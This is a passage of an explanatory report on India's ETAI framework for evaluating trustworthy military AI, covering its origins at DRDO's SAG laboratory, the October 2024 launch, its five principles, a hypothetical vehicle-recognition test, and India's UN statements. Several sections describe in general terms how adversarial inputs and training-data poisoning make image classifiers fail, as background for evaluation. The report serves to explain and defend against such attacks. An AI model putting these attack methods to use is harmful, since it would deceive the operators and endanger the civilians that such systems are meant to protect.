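# India's ETAI framework for trustworthy military AI: its development and October 2024 launch

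## Indian defence AI before ETAI, 2018 to mid-2024

Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) is an Indian framework, with companion guidelines, for building and assessing military AI systems. General Anil Chauhan, the Chief of Defence Staff, and Samir V. Kamat, chairman of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), launched it in New Delhi on 17 October 2024. According to DRDO's *Framework & Guidelines to integrate Trustworthy AI into critical defence operations unveiled* (2024), the framework is based on five principles, and Chauhan credited it to the Scientific Analysis Group (SAG), a DRDO laboratory.

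### DRDO and the forces it supplies

DRDO, the research department among the five departments of India's Ministry of Defence, designs sensors, weapons and related equipment for use on land, in the air, at sea, in space and in cyber operations. The ministry's *Annual Report 2023-24* reports 35 DRDO laboratories and units. DRDO dates from 1958, according to the parliamentary Standing Committee on Defence's *A Review of the Working of the Defence Research and Development Organisation* (2023). In August 2023 it had about 21,700 staff, including about 6,700 in its scientific service. Its 2023-24 budget was Rs 23,264 crore (a crore is ten million), a little over 5 per cent of the defence budget.

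DRDO develops equipment, and state-owned and private firms manufacture most of it under licence. The army, navy and air force are its "users". Most projects start from the forces' long-term plan or from an immediate requirement. The ministry told the committee that users take part from the concept stage onwards, through design reviews, project monitoring and regular meetings with each service. The equipment then goes through trials. The ship-launched version of a lightweight torpedo, for instance, had completed its technical trials and a round of trials with users attending, and the users were then conducting their own evaluation. A DRDO laboratory can therefore devise a method for judging AI systems, but the method will have little influence on procurement unless the services write it into their requirements and trials.

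The Chief of Defence Staff is on the users' side of this arrangement. The government announced the post in August 2019. According to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves creation of the post of Chief of Defence Staff*, he is the defence minister's principal military adviser on matters concerning all three services, heads the ministry's Department of Military Affairs and chairs the committee of service chiefs. He does not command those chiefs; the cabinet withheld that power so that he could give impartial advice. He influences equipment choices by sitting on the Defence Acquisition Council and ranking the services' competing requests for major purchases.

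### CAIR and SAG

DRDO's main AI laboratory is the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (CAIR) in Bengaluru. DRDO describes CAIR's field as AI, robotics, command and control, and information and communication security, and counts secure battlefield communication among its main products. CAIR's published charter also includes delivering systems to defence and government users and transferring technology to Indian industry. One clause requires the laboratory to adapt AI for military use with attention to dependability, scarce resources and security against adversaries. CAIR's tasks listed in DRDO's *AI/ML Technology* include machine translation for intelligence work, document summarisation, text analytics and speech processing.

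SAG, in Delhi, works on cryptology, the making and breaking of codes, and on information and cyber security. DRDO gives SAG's main charter as developing tools and techniques for IT and communication systems. The more specific mission statement in DRDO's *Scientific Analysis Group (SAG)* covers analysing security and IT products, and building facilities for electronic probing and for the study of signals and protocols. Much of this amounts to looking for weaknesses in finished systems.

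DRDO's *Cyber, Information & Communication Security*, a list of development tasks by laboratory, assigns SAG the automation of cryptanalysis (code-breaking) and the security evaluation of blockchain networks, storage systems and smart devices. It also assigns SAG "Evaluation of Trustworthiness of AI-enabled Systems" under the same heading, "Security Evaluation", which groups this task with SAG's usual work of testing networks and devices. The list is undated, so it does not show when SAG took up the evaluation of AI systems. The division of work between the laboratories is loose, since CAIR also has encryption tasks on the list and SAG builds AI tools to automate security assessments.

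It is safe to infer from three documents that CAIR and SAG reported to the same director general in 2024. DRDO groups its laboratories into clusters, each under a director general, and in December 2023 the Standing Committee on Defence listed both laboratories in the cluster for microelectronic devices and computational systems. The cluster's current page, DRDO's *Micro Electronic Devices, Computational Systems & Cyber Security (MCC)*, still lists both. Suma Varughese, who had spent most of her career on airborne radar, took charge of the cluster on 1 January 2022, according to DRDO's *Ms Suma Varughese*, and she still held the post when she spoke at the ETAI launch.

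### The task force and the order of 2019

National policy on military AI began outside DRDO. In early 2018 the Ministry of Defence's Department of Defence Production, which oversees the state-owned arms firms, appointed a task force under N. Chandrasekaran, chairman of Tata Sons, the holding company of the Tata group. The department's order, as quoted in the defence magazine FORCE, presented AI as a dual-use technology that could drive economic growth and confer military superiority. The ministry told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that the task force would study possible military uses of AI and the state of its development elsewhere. The department's *Implementation of the recommendations of the multi-stakeholder Task Force* (2019) dates the founding order to 2 February 2018, but a later ministerial reply, which appears in Indian Defence Industries' *DPSUs Complete 26 of 61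 AI projects*, puts the start in March.

Chandrasekaran's group reported in June 2018. It recommended making AI part of defence strategy and setting up a high-level council, a project agency to advance the work, and an office to manage data. It also called for larger data centres with a shared network of test beds, AI courses in all defence training institutions, and Rs 1,000 crore a year for five years.

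The ministry acted on the report with an order on 8 February 2019 creating two bodies. The defence minister chairs one, the Defence AI Council. Its members include the three service chiefs, the defence secretary, the head of DRDO, the national cyber security coordinator and people from industry and universities. The Chief of Defence Staff is not listed because the post did not yet exist. The council is to meet twice a year to give strategic direction, address data-sharing problems and review proposals for acquiring technology. It must also review the "ethical, safe, secure and privacy assured usage of AI in defence".

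The Defence AI Project Agency, under the secretary for defence production, handles the executive work. It chooses common software and hardware for AI development, adopts standards for developing and delivering projects, ranks proposed uses, and checks that projects are completed on time, within budget and to a good standard.

The funding was two fifths of what the task force had recommended. Each of the three service headquarters had to set aside Rs 100 crore a year for five years from its existing budget, and the agency was to receive another Rs 100 crore a year, for a total of Rs 400 crore a year. The order has no separate clause on the proposed test beds, so the agency would have to pay for any test beds from its general allocation.

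The ministry had assigned responsibility for trustworthiness without specifying what to check. The council was to review whether military AI was safe and ethical, but the order contains no criteria for either. The agency was to adopt standards, but it was given no deadline and no list of them. Neither body received an explicit power to stop a system from entering service. In *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from the think tank Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies, Gowri (2025) finds the same weakness in the arrangements as a whole. They provide coordination, but they depend on internal practice and carry no penalties. Gowri wrote a year after the ETAI launch, but the description applies equally to 2019.

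### Roadmaps, products and DRDO's first AI guidelines

Under the new policy, the ministry drew up an AI roadmap for each of its sixteen state-owned defence firms, which include the aircraft maker Hindustan Aeronautics and the electronics company Bharat Electronics. On 28 March 2022 Ajay Bhatt, the minister of state for defence, told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, that the roadmaps contained 61 projects and that the firms had completed 26. By 1 August the roadmaps contained 70 projects, of which 40 were complete, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology* (2022). The ministry also exhibited 75 military AI products that July, and the defence secretary, Ajay Kumar, said more than 100 others were in development, as Business Standard reported.

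The services had meanwhile set up an AI sub-committee and a joint working group, written data policies and appointed data management officers. All of this is evidence of activity but only weak evidence of quality, because Bhatt did not tell parliament whether "completed" meant a working prototype, a delivered product, or a system that a service had tested and accepted.

Bhatt's reply of 1 August also contained the first public notice of a DRDO document on AI. He wrote that "Artificial Intelligence framework and guidelines for projects and programmes in DRDO have been issued", and added that all of DRDO's system laboratories had started AI technology groups to bring AI features into their products. He did not give the document's author, date or contents. The press reports, including Daily Excelsior's *Artificial Intelligence roadmap for all defence PSUs put in place* and India Strategic's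 *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology*, repeated the sentence without adding to it. Bhatt's earlier reply of 25 March 2022, reprinted in Communications Today's *DRDO establishes CoEs to develop advanced technologies for military*, mentions the technology groups but not the guidelines. DRDO may have issued the guidelines in the four months between the two replies, or Bhatt may have left them out in March.

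The earlier guidelines are easily confused with ETAI because the names are similar. Judging by their title, they apply to DRDO's own projects and programmes, whereas DRDO presented ETAI two years later as a framework for the armed forces, written for developers and evaluators. The ETAI launch statement does not mention the earlier guidelines, and nothing Bhatt told parliament connects them with SAG. They may have been a forerunner of ETAI, but it would be a guess to read his sentence as an early announcement of it.

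### What acceptance tests miss in a learned model

Engineers verify that new equipment meets its written specification and validate that it does what its users need. A radar can pass verification but fail validation if, for instance, it detects aircraft at the required range and its crew cannot read the display in sunlight.

Military acceptance tests cover many of the harsh conditions and enemy actions that equipment may face. The Standing Committee on Defence lists 74 DRDO test facilities open to industry, including chambers for heat, cold, dust and driving rain, rigs for vibration and shock, equipment for measuring electromagnetic interference, and vehicle tracks with mud, sand and potholes. None is listed as a facility for testing AI models, though DRDO may have some that it does not offer to outside firms. User trials then test equipment in realistic operation, sometimes against a simulated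 enemy. An air defence radar called Atulya, for example, completed electronic warfare trials in January 2022.

Tests of this kind work because physical equipment mostly changes its behaviour gradually. An engine that runs at minus 20 degrees and at plus 45 will almost certainly run at 10. Testers can't assume this of a learned model, which is software that bases its behaviour on patterns in training examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Nobody can fully specify what a tank looks like in every light, season and state of camouflage, so the model has to learn from examples. It may recognise tanks very well in desert photographs but miss them in snow, and it may report the wrong answer with high confidence.

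Suppose a model labels *n* test images without a mistake. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5 per cent when *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So if a model labels 3,000 images correctly, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below about one in a thousand. This holds only while the images in service come from the same mix of conditions as the test images. A new camera or a posting to another front can change that mix, and the old test score won't reflect the change.

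An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an AI system's inputs or training data that makes it give wrong outputs. An attacker who targets the inputs makes a small change to one that the model classifies correctly, so that the model gets it wrong although a person would still see the same object. On a battlefield, the change might be a pattern painted on the roof of a vehicle. An attacker who targets the training data, which is often called poisoning, corrupts the examples so that the model learns, for instance, to overlook any vehicle with a certain marking. Such a model can pass every test in which the marking does not appear.

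The figure of one error in a thousand describes randomly drawn images, so it is a poor guide to performance against an attacker, who searches for a failure and then repeats it. Trials against jamming do not test for this kind of deception. Crews can often see ordinary noise jamming on their screens, but a deceived classifier returns an answer that looks like any other.

The older tests remain necessary because the computer running the model still has to withstand heat and rough roads. Evaluators also have to test the model on deliberately altered inputs, check where its training data came from, and run trials in conditions the developers did not choose. They have to repeat the tests after retraining, because the new model may behave differently from the one they approved. Gowri argues for assessment that continues after deployment, drawing on a proposal from the Asser Institute, a centre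 for international law, to add situations the original data missed to the dataset once the system is in use. The units operating the system then have to do part of the evaluation by noticing and reporting its failures.

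## The launch on 17 October 2024 and who wrote the framework

The Ministry of Defence described the launch in a short press release on 17 October 2024, which DRDO (2024) reprinted the next day in its daily news collection. The ministry only paraphrased the three speakers, so the wording may be its own.

Chauhan and Kamat launched the framework and guidelines together. Chauhan's Department of Military Affairs promotes joint procurement and training for the services, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Annual Report 2024-25*. The launch therefore had the backing of both a senior figure on the users' side and the head of DRDO.

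The release names nobody from the Department of Defence Production, whose secretary oversees the Defence AI Project Agency. It also does not mention that agency or the Defence AI Council, although the 2019 order made them responsible for AI standards and for reviewing safe and ethical use. It is unclear from the release whether either body approved ETAI or saw it beforehand.

### What the speakers said

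Chauhan said that India urgently needed trustworthy AI because recent conflicts, which the ministry's release does not name, had shown how AI is revolutionising warfare. He wanted military AI systems to work as intended and to withstand an adversary's attacks. The ministry used the warning about attacks as the release's subheading.

Kamat said that reliability and robustness were no longer optional, because without them the forces risked mission failures and unintended consequences. A mission could fail if a surveillance model overlooks a vehicle. An unintended consequence might be worse, for instance if the model labels a civilian lorry as a military one. Kamat added that future operations would need AI applications that are reliable, robust, transparent and safe. As the ministry paraphrased them, neither he nor Chauhan mentioned fairness or privacy, which are also among ETAI's five principles,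 though the omission may mean little because the summary is so short.

Suma Varughese, the director general responsible for DRDO's microelectronics, computing and cyber laboratories, called ETAI a risk-based assessment framework developed specifically for defence. A risk-based assessment is stricter when a failure could do more harm, so a program that sorts maintenance records would face lighter checks than one that picks out targets. The release does not explain how evaluators should rank systems by risk.

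Varughese also said that ETAI's principles, criteria and measures apply equally to other sectors, although she described the framework as made for defence. The two statements are compatible if the principles are general and the military content lies mainly in how evaluators judge risk, but the release gives too little detail to confirm this. She promised that DRDO would play a key role in implementing the framework and provide all necessary support.

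### No procurement rule

Her promise was the closest the release came to an implementation plan. The ministry presented ETAI as part of India's approach to integrating trustworthy AI into critical defence operations, though it did not define "critical", and as a structured way for developers and evaluators to build and assess such systems. It set no procurement rule, such as requiring the services to buy only systems that meet the criteria. It also named no body to certify systems and gave no date from which anyone had to use the documents.

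India already had ways to make a framework like ETAI binding. Gowri notes that the Defence Acquisition Procedure, as revised in April 2024, has a chapter on software-intensive programmes that covers projects whose main deliverable is AI output. The services also standardise their requirements through the ministry's Directorate of Standardisation. ETAI would have had some force if the procedure had required an ETAI assessment, or if the directorate had adopted the criteria as a standard. The October 2024 release presented the ministry's method for judging military AI, but it mentioned neither step and did not make any contract depend on the method.

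### The credit to SAG

The only evidence for who wrote ETAI is one sentence in the release, which reports that Chauhan congratulated SAG for developing the framework and praised SAG's efforts to make defence AI more trustworthy. The release does not mention CAIR.

This evidence is brief but fairly strong. India's most senior military officer credited SAG at the launch, and the ministry repeated the credit in an official statement. Kamat and Varughese, who both had authority over SAG, spoke at the same event and would probably have noticed a mistake. The credit also matches DRDO's list of development tasks, which assigns SAG the evaluation of trustworthiness in AI systems.

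Chauhan credited SAG with the framework, but the ministry named no author for the companion guidelines. SAG probably wrote the guidelines too, since they exist to help developers meet the framework's criteria and DRDO launched the two together, but this is an inference. The ministry did not name any individual scientists or reviewers, or say when the work began.

It also did not describe any consultation with the services, industry or universities. Chauhan's part in the launch shows that he was willing to endorse ETAI in public, but neither his role nor any other guest's presence shows that army, navy or air force officers commented on a draft.

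Press coverage adds little to the release. The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter* (2024) and The Pioneer's *CDS launches framework for trustworthy AI in defence* (2024) follow it closely, and The Pioneer kept the release's odd phrase that the documents "mark a pivotal role" in the country's approach. The news agency UNI's story, published in Central Chronicle as *AI is revolutionising modern warfare*, repeats the credit to SAG and cites an official statement. IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, changed "mark" to "play", reprinted most of the rest almost word for word and credited the Press Information Bureau.

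Gowri in turn cites IndiaAI for the launch, and mentions Chauhan, Kamat and the five principles but does not name the framework's author. These reports are all based on the same release, so they do not independently confirm SAG's role.

Gowri's paper lists several bodies through which DRDO pursues AI and other critical technologies, including CAIR and two Young Scientist Laboratories, one for AI and one for cognitive technologies. It does not list SAG. A reader who knew only these names might wrongly credit CAIR with writing ETAI, though Gowri does not claim this.

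### What DRDO's newsletters record

DRDO's monthly newsletter, a natural place for an account of the drafting, does not mention ETAI in its November or December 2024 issues. The November issue covers events in Delhi on the days before and after the launch, a research board's celebration on 16 October and an industry workshop on 18 October (DRDO, 2024). The December issue covers a technology management conference that Chauhan opened by video link on 24 October, with Kamat as guest of honour (DRDO, 2024).

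The newsletter has a correspondent at each laboratory, including SAG, and SAG may not have sent in an item. A laboratory that works on codes may also be used to saying little about itself. Lack of space can't be the reason, because each issue has 36 pages and the November one reported on a badminton tournament in which SAG took part.

DRDO has used its newsletter to publicise the involvement of users in other projects. In November, it reported that the three services had been associated with a portable air defence missile from the beginning and had taken part in its development trials. It also reported that subject experts had helped to validate a psychological screening tool for choosing infantry soldiers for specialised roles, and that the Infantry School and the Army Training Command had supported field trials and on-site evaluations. DRDO published nothing similar about ETAI in either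 issue. SAG may still have consulted people, but evidence of that would have to come from elsewhere.

Both issues mention CAIR in connection with other events. On 18 October, the day after the launch, it received three technologies that small companies had developed with support from a DRDO fund: a drone for searching indoor spaces, a simulator for unmanned vehicles, and a product called "Data Assessment Active Learning and Believability for Visual Data". Judging by its name, the last helps engineers select and check the images used to train a model, which is relevant to trustworthiness. On 23 October CAIR's director, Rituraj Kumar, briefed Air Vice Marshal Rajiva Ranjan of the Integrated Defence Staff, the services' joint headquarters, and the laboratory demonstrated its work on robotics, intelligent systems and secure communication.

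DRDO did not connect any of this with ETAI. There is no record in the release or the newsletters that CAIR's scientists read a draft, though they could easily have done so because CAIR and SAG belong to the same cluster.

The December issue contains one item about SAG's own research. On 26 November the laboratory signed a five-year agreement with the National Institute of Technology in Delhi for joint projects and training in subjects including AI and machine learning, network security, cryptology and quantum computing. The agreement shows that SAG was pursuing AI research alongside its older work on codes and security. SAG signed it almost six weeks after the launch, so it is not evidence that the institute helped to write ETAI.

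### Why a code-breaking laboratory might stress attack

SAG's background may explain some of the launch's emphasis on hostile attack. This is an inference, because neither the ministry nor DRDO explained why SAG did the work.

Cryptanalysts assume that an intelligent opponent is studying the system. By long-standing convention, they judge a cipher as if the enemy knows exactly how it works and lacks only the secret key. In a standard method called the chosen-plaintext attack, analysts have the cipher encrypt messages they choose and compare the results for clues about the key.

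An attacker can probe an image classifier in much the same way, by submitting a picture, altering a few pixels and watching how the model's confidence changes. The attacker keeps only the alterations that push the model towards a wrong answer, and after enough attempts may have a picture that fools it. Codebreakers are likely to look for such a picture early on, while a team building the classifier may be more concerned with its average accuracy.

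The comparison has limits. A cryptanalyst who recovers a key knows that the attack has succeeded, but nobody can define success as exactly for a model that recognises vehicles, and deciding which of its errors matter takes knowledge of the mission. Many failures also involve no opponent, such as those caused by snow or a new camera, and SAG's experience would help less with these.

The emphasis on enemy attacks also has a simpler explanation. Any chief of defence staff is likely to worry about what an enemy might do to a new system, whoever wrote the test. CAIR's charter also calls for AI that is secure against adversaries, so a framework from CAIR might have stressed attacks just as much.

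The choice of SAG also affects how independent ETAI assessments can be. SAG's usual work includes examining products for weaknesses, which gives it some distance from the teams at CAIR that build AI systems. But both laboratories answered to Varughese, who promised DRDO a key role in implementation. If SAG or another DRDO laboratory does the assessments, DRDO will judge some of its own products by criteria it wrote.

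Evaluators need to see the training data, the model and the design records. This closeness can help, because a developer may share secret material more readily within DRDO than with an outside body. But evaluators may also hesitate to fail a colleague's project. The release does not provide for an outside evaluator, though the services could fill that role by applying the ETAI criteria in their user trials.

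## What the framework and guidelines contain

Neither DRDO nor the Ministry of Defence appears to have published the full text of the ETAI Framework or the ETAI Guidelines. The fullest official account of their content is a four-sentence paragraph at the end of the launch release, which DRDO reprinted. The paragraph names the framework's five principles and explains how the two documents relate, but gives no criteria or measures.

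### Principles, criteria and measures

The framework starts from five broad principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. It then sets out criteria for judging whether an AI system is trustworthy. The guidelines list measures that developers can take to meet those criteria in the AI pipeline, which runs from collecting data through training and testing to deploying and monitoring a model.

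As a hypothetical example, a robustness criterion could require a vehicle-recognition model to stay above a certain accuracy in bad weather. A matching measure could require developers to collect images in fog and rain before training and keep some of them for testing. Even if developers did all of this, the model might still fail the criterion because it may have learned little from the extra images. An evaluator therefore needs test results as well as a record of what the developers did.

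One measure can also serve several criteria. If developers record the source of every training image, they support both security and transparency, because evaluators can look for poisoned data and users can find out which conditions the images don't cover.

Gowri writes that the framework's criteria apply throughout the development life cycle. This may be a loose paraphrase, because the release on which Gowri relied places only the measures in the pipeline, not the criteria. Applying the criteria throughout would still be sensible. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper by experts from defence ministries, industry and universities, recommends checking a model on the computers used to develop it and again on the equipment that will carry it. Engineers may have to shrink a model to fit a drone's processor, and the smaller version can make mistakes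 that the original did not.

### The five principles

DRDO has not published its definitions of the principles. The definitions below draw mainly on the annexes to the European white paper, and the military examples do not come from ETAI.

A reliable system gives consistently correct results in the conditions it was built for, while a robust system maintains its performance when conditions change. For example, a model that counts aircraft on an airfield from satellite photographs is reliable if its count is right day after day, and robust if the count is still right after a snowfall.

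Safety means preventing harm to people, equipment or the environment, whether from a fault, a bad design or an operator's mistake. Security means preventing deliberate interference, such as stealing information, altering data or disabling a system. A driverless supply truck is safe if it stops when a soldier steps into the road, and secure if an enemy cannot feed it a false route. These aims can conflict, since a truck that stops for every obstacle is easy to ambush.

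Transparency means giving people appropriate information about a system, including its purpose, its known limits and how its developers trained it. For example, an engineer at a Himalayan airbase who receives a warning about a helicopter gearbox should be able to find out that the model was trained only on data from helicopters on the coast. The European annex treats explainability, the ability to show how a system arrived at an output, as a separate property. ETAI may include explainability under transparency, but the release does not mention it.

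The European annex has no entry for fairness. The closest is bias, a systematic difference in how a system treats certain objects, people or groups. A face-matching system at a checkpoint would be unfair if it wrongly stopped 4 per cent of travellers from one region but only 1 per cent of those from another.

Privacy applies to personal data and is narrower than military secrecy, which also covers things like radar frequencies. If an army trained a model on soldiers' medical records to predict injuries, protecting their privacy would require limiting who sees the records and preventing anyone from recovering an individual's details by querying the model.

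### What "risk-based" usually means

At the launch, Varughese called ETAI risk-based. In safety engineering, risk-based assessments usually sort systems into assurance levels by how severe a failure would be, and the level determines how much evidence evaluators demand. Civil aviation software has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could cause a crash, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety.

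The level depends on a system's use as much as on its error rate. A model that examines 200 vehicles a day and gets 5 per cent wrong makes ten mistakes. These may only waste time if an analyst checks every result before anyone acts on it, but one of them could kill a lorry driver if the model directs a weapon.

An assessor therefore needs to know how much the system does by itself. The European Defence Agency's annex on trustworthiness properties gives a five-level scale for weapons. At level 1, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At level 3, a program selects targets, but a person must approve each attack. At level 5, the program selects and attacks targets without further human involvement.

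The European white paper also uses risk to decide what to test. It proposes that engineers list the risks before the critical design review, where officials examine the detailed design, and give each risk a remedy and a way to measure whether the remedy worked. Trials then show how much risk remains, and the people responsible for the system decide whether to accept it. Varughese's description of ETAI fits this process and a scale of assurance levels equally well.

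DRDO has not published ETAI's risk levels or the thresholds a system must reach at each level, and it has not named the assessors. Some of this information may be in another DRDO document, since Asianet Newsable's *DRDO DG calls for indigenous AI, warns against foreign models in defence* mentions separate guidelines for validating and verifying AI.

### A hypothetical test of a vehicle-recognition model

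Suppose evaluators test a model that distinguishes military from civilian vehicles. They use 1,000 images taken in clear weather, 1,000 taken in fog, and 1,000 that an adversary has altered. This procedure is not ETAI's, and the numbers are invented.

| Test images | Correct | Error rate | 95% margin of error | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 950 | 5% | ±1.4 points | Reliability |
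| Fog | 880 | 12% | ±2.0 points | Robustness |
| Adversarial attack | 600 | 40% | ±3.0 points | Robustness, security |

The margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the error rate and *n* is the number of images. The rows differ by much more than the margins, so luck in the choice of images does not explain the differences. The margin in the last row applies only to the kind of attack the evaluators tried, and another kind might do better or worse.

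The model classified 950 clear images correctly but only 600 altered ones. If the altered images are versions of the clear ones, the attack changed at least 350 correct answers into wrong ones. The average of the three rows, 81 per cent, would hide this weakness.

The attack result could count under either of two ETAI principles. The European annex includes resistance to altered inputs in its reliability tests and simulated attacks in its robustness tests, but an evaluator might reasonably classify both under security. The published description of ETAI doesn't specify which principle applies. The three results don't measure transparency or privacy, and they are relevant to fairness only if the evaluators compare error rates between groups, such as vehicles typical of different regions.

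The European Defence Agency's annex on risk suggests what the developers could do next. To handle the fog, they could collect more images taken in poor visibility, create synthetic ones to fill gaps, and retrain the model. To defend against the attack, they could add altered images with correct labels to the training data. The annex warns that such defences can reduce a model's general performance and that none works against every attack, so the developers should repeat all three tests. They also need new test images, because a model can score well on images it has already seen without having improved.

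Suppose the retrained model gets 940 clear images right, 920 in fog and 780 under attack. The gains in fog and under attack are too large to be chance. The model gets ten fewer clear images right than before, but that could easily be chance, because the margin of error for that comparison is about two percentage points.

In wartime, developers may not have time to repeat the full approval process after retraining a model. The white paper gives the example of an enemy who covers anti-aircraft missile batteries with vegetation overnight, so that a model on a fighter aircraft no longer detects them and needs retraining before the next mission. It calls for approval authorities to help devise a faster process. DRDO has not said publicly how much of an ETAI assessment developers must repeat after retraining.

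Even with the improved results, nobody outside DRDO could say whether the model passes. If the thresholds were 90 per cent in clear weather, 85 in fog and 50 under attack, the original model would pass too. The retrained model would still fail if the threshold under attack were 80 per cent. A threshold of 50 per cent under attack might suit a tool that sorts photographs for an analyst, but even 80 per cent may be too low for a system that directs weapons.

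Whoever sets the threshold would also have to specify which mistakes it counts. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 clear images show military vehicles. If all 50 of the original model's errors are missed military vehicles, it finds half of the military vehicles. If all 50 are false alarms, it finds every military vehicle, but a third of the vehicles it reports as military are civilian. Its overall accuracy is 95 per cent in both cases. The European annex notes that overall accuracy is a poor measure when one class is much rarer than another, and recommends measures that account for missed targets and false alarms.

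Thresholds also depend on how the system works. According to the risk annex, one wrong answer matters less for a system that uses video than for one that uses a single image. If a model is right on 88 per cent of foggy frames and its errors are independent, a majority vote over three frames is right about 96 per cent of the time. But successive frames show the same vehicle in the same fog, so the errors are not independent and the real gain would be smaller.

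### What the European Defence Agency published

The agency, which supports military cooperation between European Union countries, released its white paper and annexes in May 2025, seven months after the ETAI launch. They show how much an outsider can learn from a published scheme. The properties annex covers 45 numbered properties and gives each a definition and, where possible, a way to measure it. For reliability it lists five tests:

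- performance on data similar to the training data
- performance on data that differs somewhat from it
- the ability to recognise data that is very different
- the accuracy of the system's stated confidence
- resistance to adversarial inputs

Some properties have a formula. Availability, for example, is the mean time to failure divided by the sum of the mean times to failure and recovery. A system that averages 198 hours before failing and two hours to recover is therefore available 99 per cent of the time. The risk annex links properties to dangers and remedies. For training data that does not match the real world, it lists differences in climate and daylight among the causes, bias and reliability among the properties to measure, and retraining among the remedies.

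With this much detail about ETAI, an outsider could at least tell which tests a system had undergone and repeat some of them. But the European documents have large gaps too. The annex has no metric for 14 of the 45 properties, including predictability, and its only recommendation for bias is "a statistical approach". Its five reliability tests come from an article with a caution in its title that better reliability metrics may not make AI more reliable.

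The European documents also set no general pass thresholds. The risk annex recommends adapting them to each use, because loose standards make a system unsafe and overly strict ones make it inefficient. Britain's AI ethics principles for defence similarly require a system to perform "within acceptable performance parameters" without setting general thresholds, and *Measuring Robustness*, a British discussion card on military ethics, includes the question of how to decide what is robust enough. DRDO may therefore have good reason not to set one threshold for every system. It could still publish how assessors choose one, unless that would reveal to an enemy which weaknesses the forces tolerate.

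### Human responsibility for the use of force

None of the five principles makes a person responsible for the use of force. A critic could object that a weapon might be accurate, secure, well documented and unbiased, and protect personal data, yet still attack without anyone having made the decision. The European annex does include accountability, responsibility and controllability among its properties.

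In ETAI's defence, it is a method for evaluating systems, and only people can be held responsible. India's submission to the United Nations, *AI in the military domain and its implications for international peace*, calls human judgement and oversight essential in one paragraph and covers ETAI's principles in another. The European annex offers some support for this division, because it has no real test for responsibility or accountability. It refers readers to its transparency entry for one and to outside research for the other.

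This answers only part of the objection, because a system's design affects whether people can carry out their duty. An officer cannot exercise judgement over a weapon that allows two seconds to approve a target or has no way to abort an attack. Evaluators can test for both, and the European annex covers such features under controllability, which it defines as a property of the system. ETAI's unpublished criteria may include something similar under safety or transparency. If they do not, ETAI assessors could pass a weapon whose operators cannot in practice exercise the oversight that India calls essential.

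## How ETAI has been used and judged, 2025 to 2026

Most of the public evidence of how India has used ETAI since the launch comes from the United Nations, where Indian representatives have cited it in at least four statements. There is much less evidence that anyone has applied it to a military system in India.

### ETAI at the United Nations

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. India was one of 30 countries that contributed to the resulting report, according to NDTV. The Government of India's *UNSG Submission* (2025) says the country "is developing" a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in defence, although Chauhan and Kamat had launched ETAI months earlier. The submission lists the framework's five principles and offers them as a foundation for discussing how to regulate military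 AI.

On 24 September 2025, George, a secretary in India's foreign ministry, told the UN Security Council that India "has developed" the framework, a change from the tense used earlier (George, 2025, *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*). George did not list the principles or say what had happened since the submission.

The change of wording is unexplained. It may refer to continuing work on ETAI, such as revisions or detailed test methods, or it may be a careless choice of words, although the submission is headed "Updated Version", so there was at least one chance to correct it. One verb is not enough evidence to conclude that the documents launched in October 2024 were unfinished.

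India promoted ETAI in Geneva on 15 June 2026, at informal talks on military AI that the UN disarmament office convened with the Netherlands and South Korea. India co-sponsored the talks and presented the framework at its own side event that day. Its ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, told the main meeting that ETAI could inform wider international discussions. NDTV does not report what the presenters showed at the side event, or whether they explained the criteria behind the five principles.

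On 21 October 2026 Kamaljeet Sehrawat, a member of the Lok Sabha, repeated to the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that India "has developed a domestic framework". The word "developing" in the headline of IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026) was the news agency's, so it does not show that India had gone back to its earlier wording.

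### India's position on military AI rules

India wants international rules to cover the uses of military AI, not the underlying technology. It also opposes restrictions on access to technology for civilian development. The Government of India's *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), a paper for the UN expert group on these weapons, sets out this position in most detail. The paper does not mention ETAI, but it shows what India would accept from other countries on testing.

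India supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law that protects civilians and limits how armies fight. It considers a weapon fully autonomous if no human is involved while it identifies, selects and attacks a target. For other autonomous weapons, it favours letting each country regulate their use under its own policies. It would exclude from the rules uncrewed vehicles, weapons already in service under human control or supervision, and weapons not designed for use against people. A missile that picks out radar sets by itself would probably be excluded.

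Under a separate heading, India lists "robust testing, evaluation, and certification norms" among the practices that countries should adopt voluntarily, along with automatic shutdown features and regular training for operators and commanders.

This makes the proposed ban hard to enforce. Whether a weapon can comply with humanitarian law depends partly on whether it can tell a soldier from a civilian, which nobody can know without testing it. If testing is voluntary and each country applies the rules to itself, a government could declare its own weapon lawful on little evidence. India could reply that a binding international test would be unworkable because no army will show its test results to a rival. It does propose that states voluntarily exchange technical risk assessments. India could still make ETAI compulsory at home.

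India's position that only uses should be regulated also conflicts somewhat with offering ETAI's principles as a basis for regulation. Robustness and transparency are largely properties of a system, and evaluators judge them by examining the model and its training data, the technology India wants to keep out of international rules. The two positions are easier to reconcile if how strictly a system is assessed depends on its use. Suma Varughese's description of ETAI as risk-based suggests that it does, but India has not made this argument at the UN.

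India's general position on human control has been consistent. In its submission the Government of India called human judgement and oversight essential, and Singh said in Geneva that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines". The government is more flexible in the weapons paper, where it accepts that oversight may take various forms and come at various stages of a weapon's life. An officer could approve every attack, or could set the area and time limit for a mission and let the weapon choose targets within them. India holds the human operator or user responsible in either case, but an operator has much less chance to prevent a mistake in the second.

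### The summits in Seoul and A Coruña

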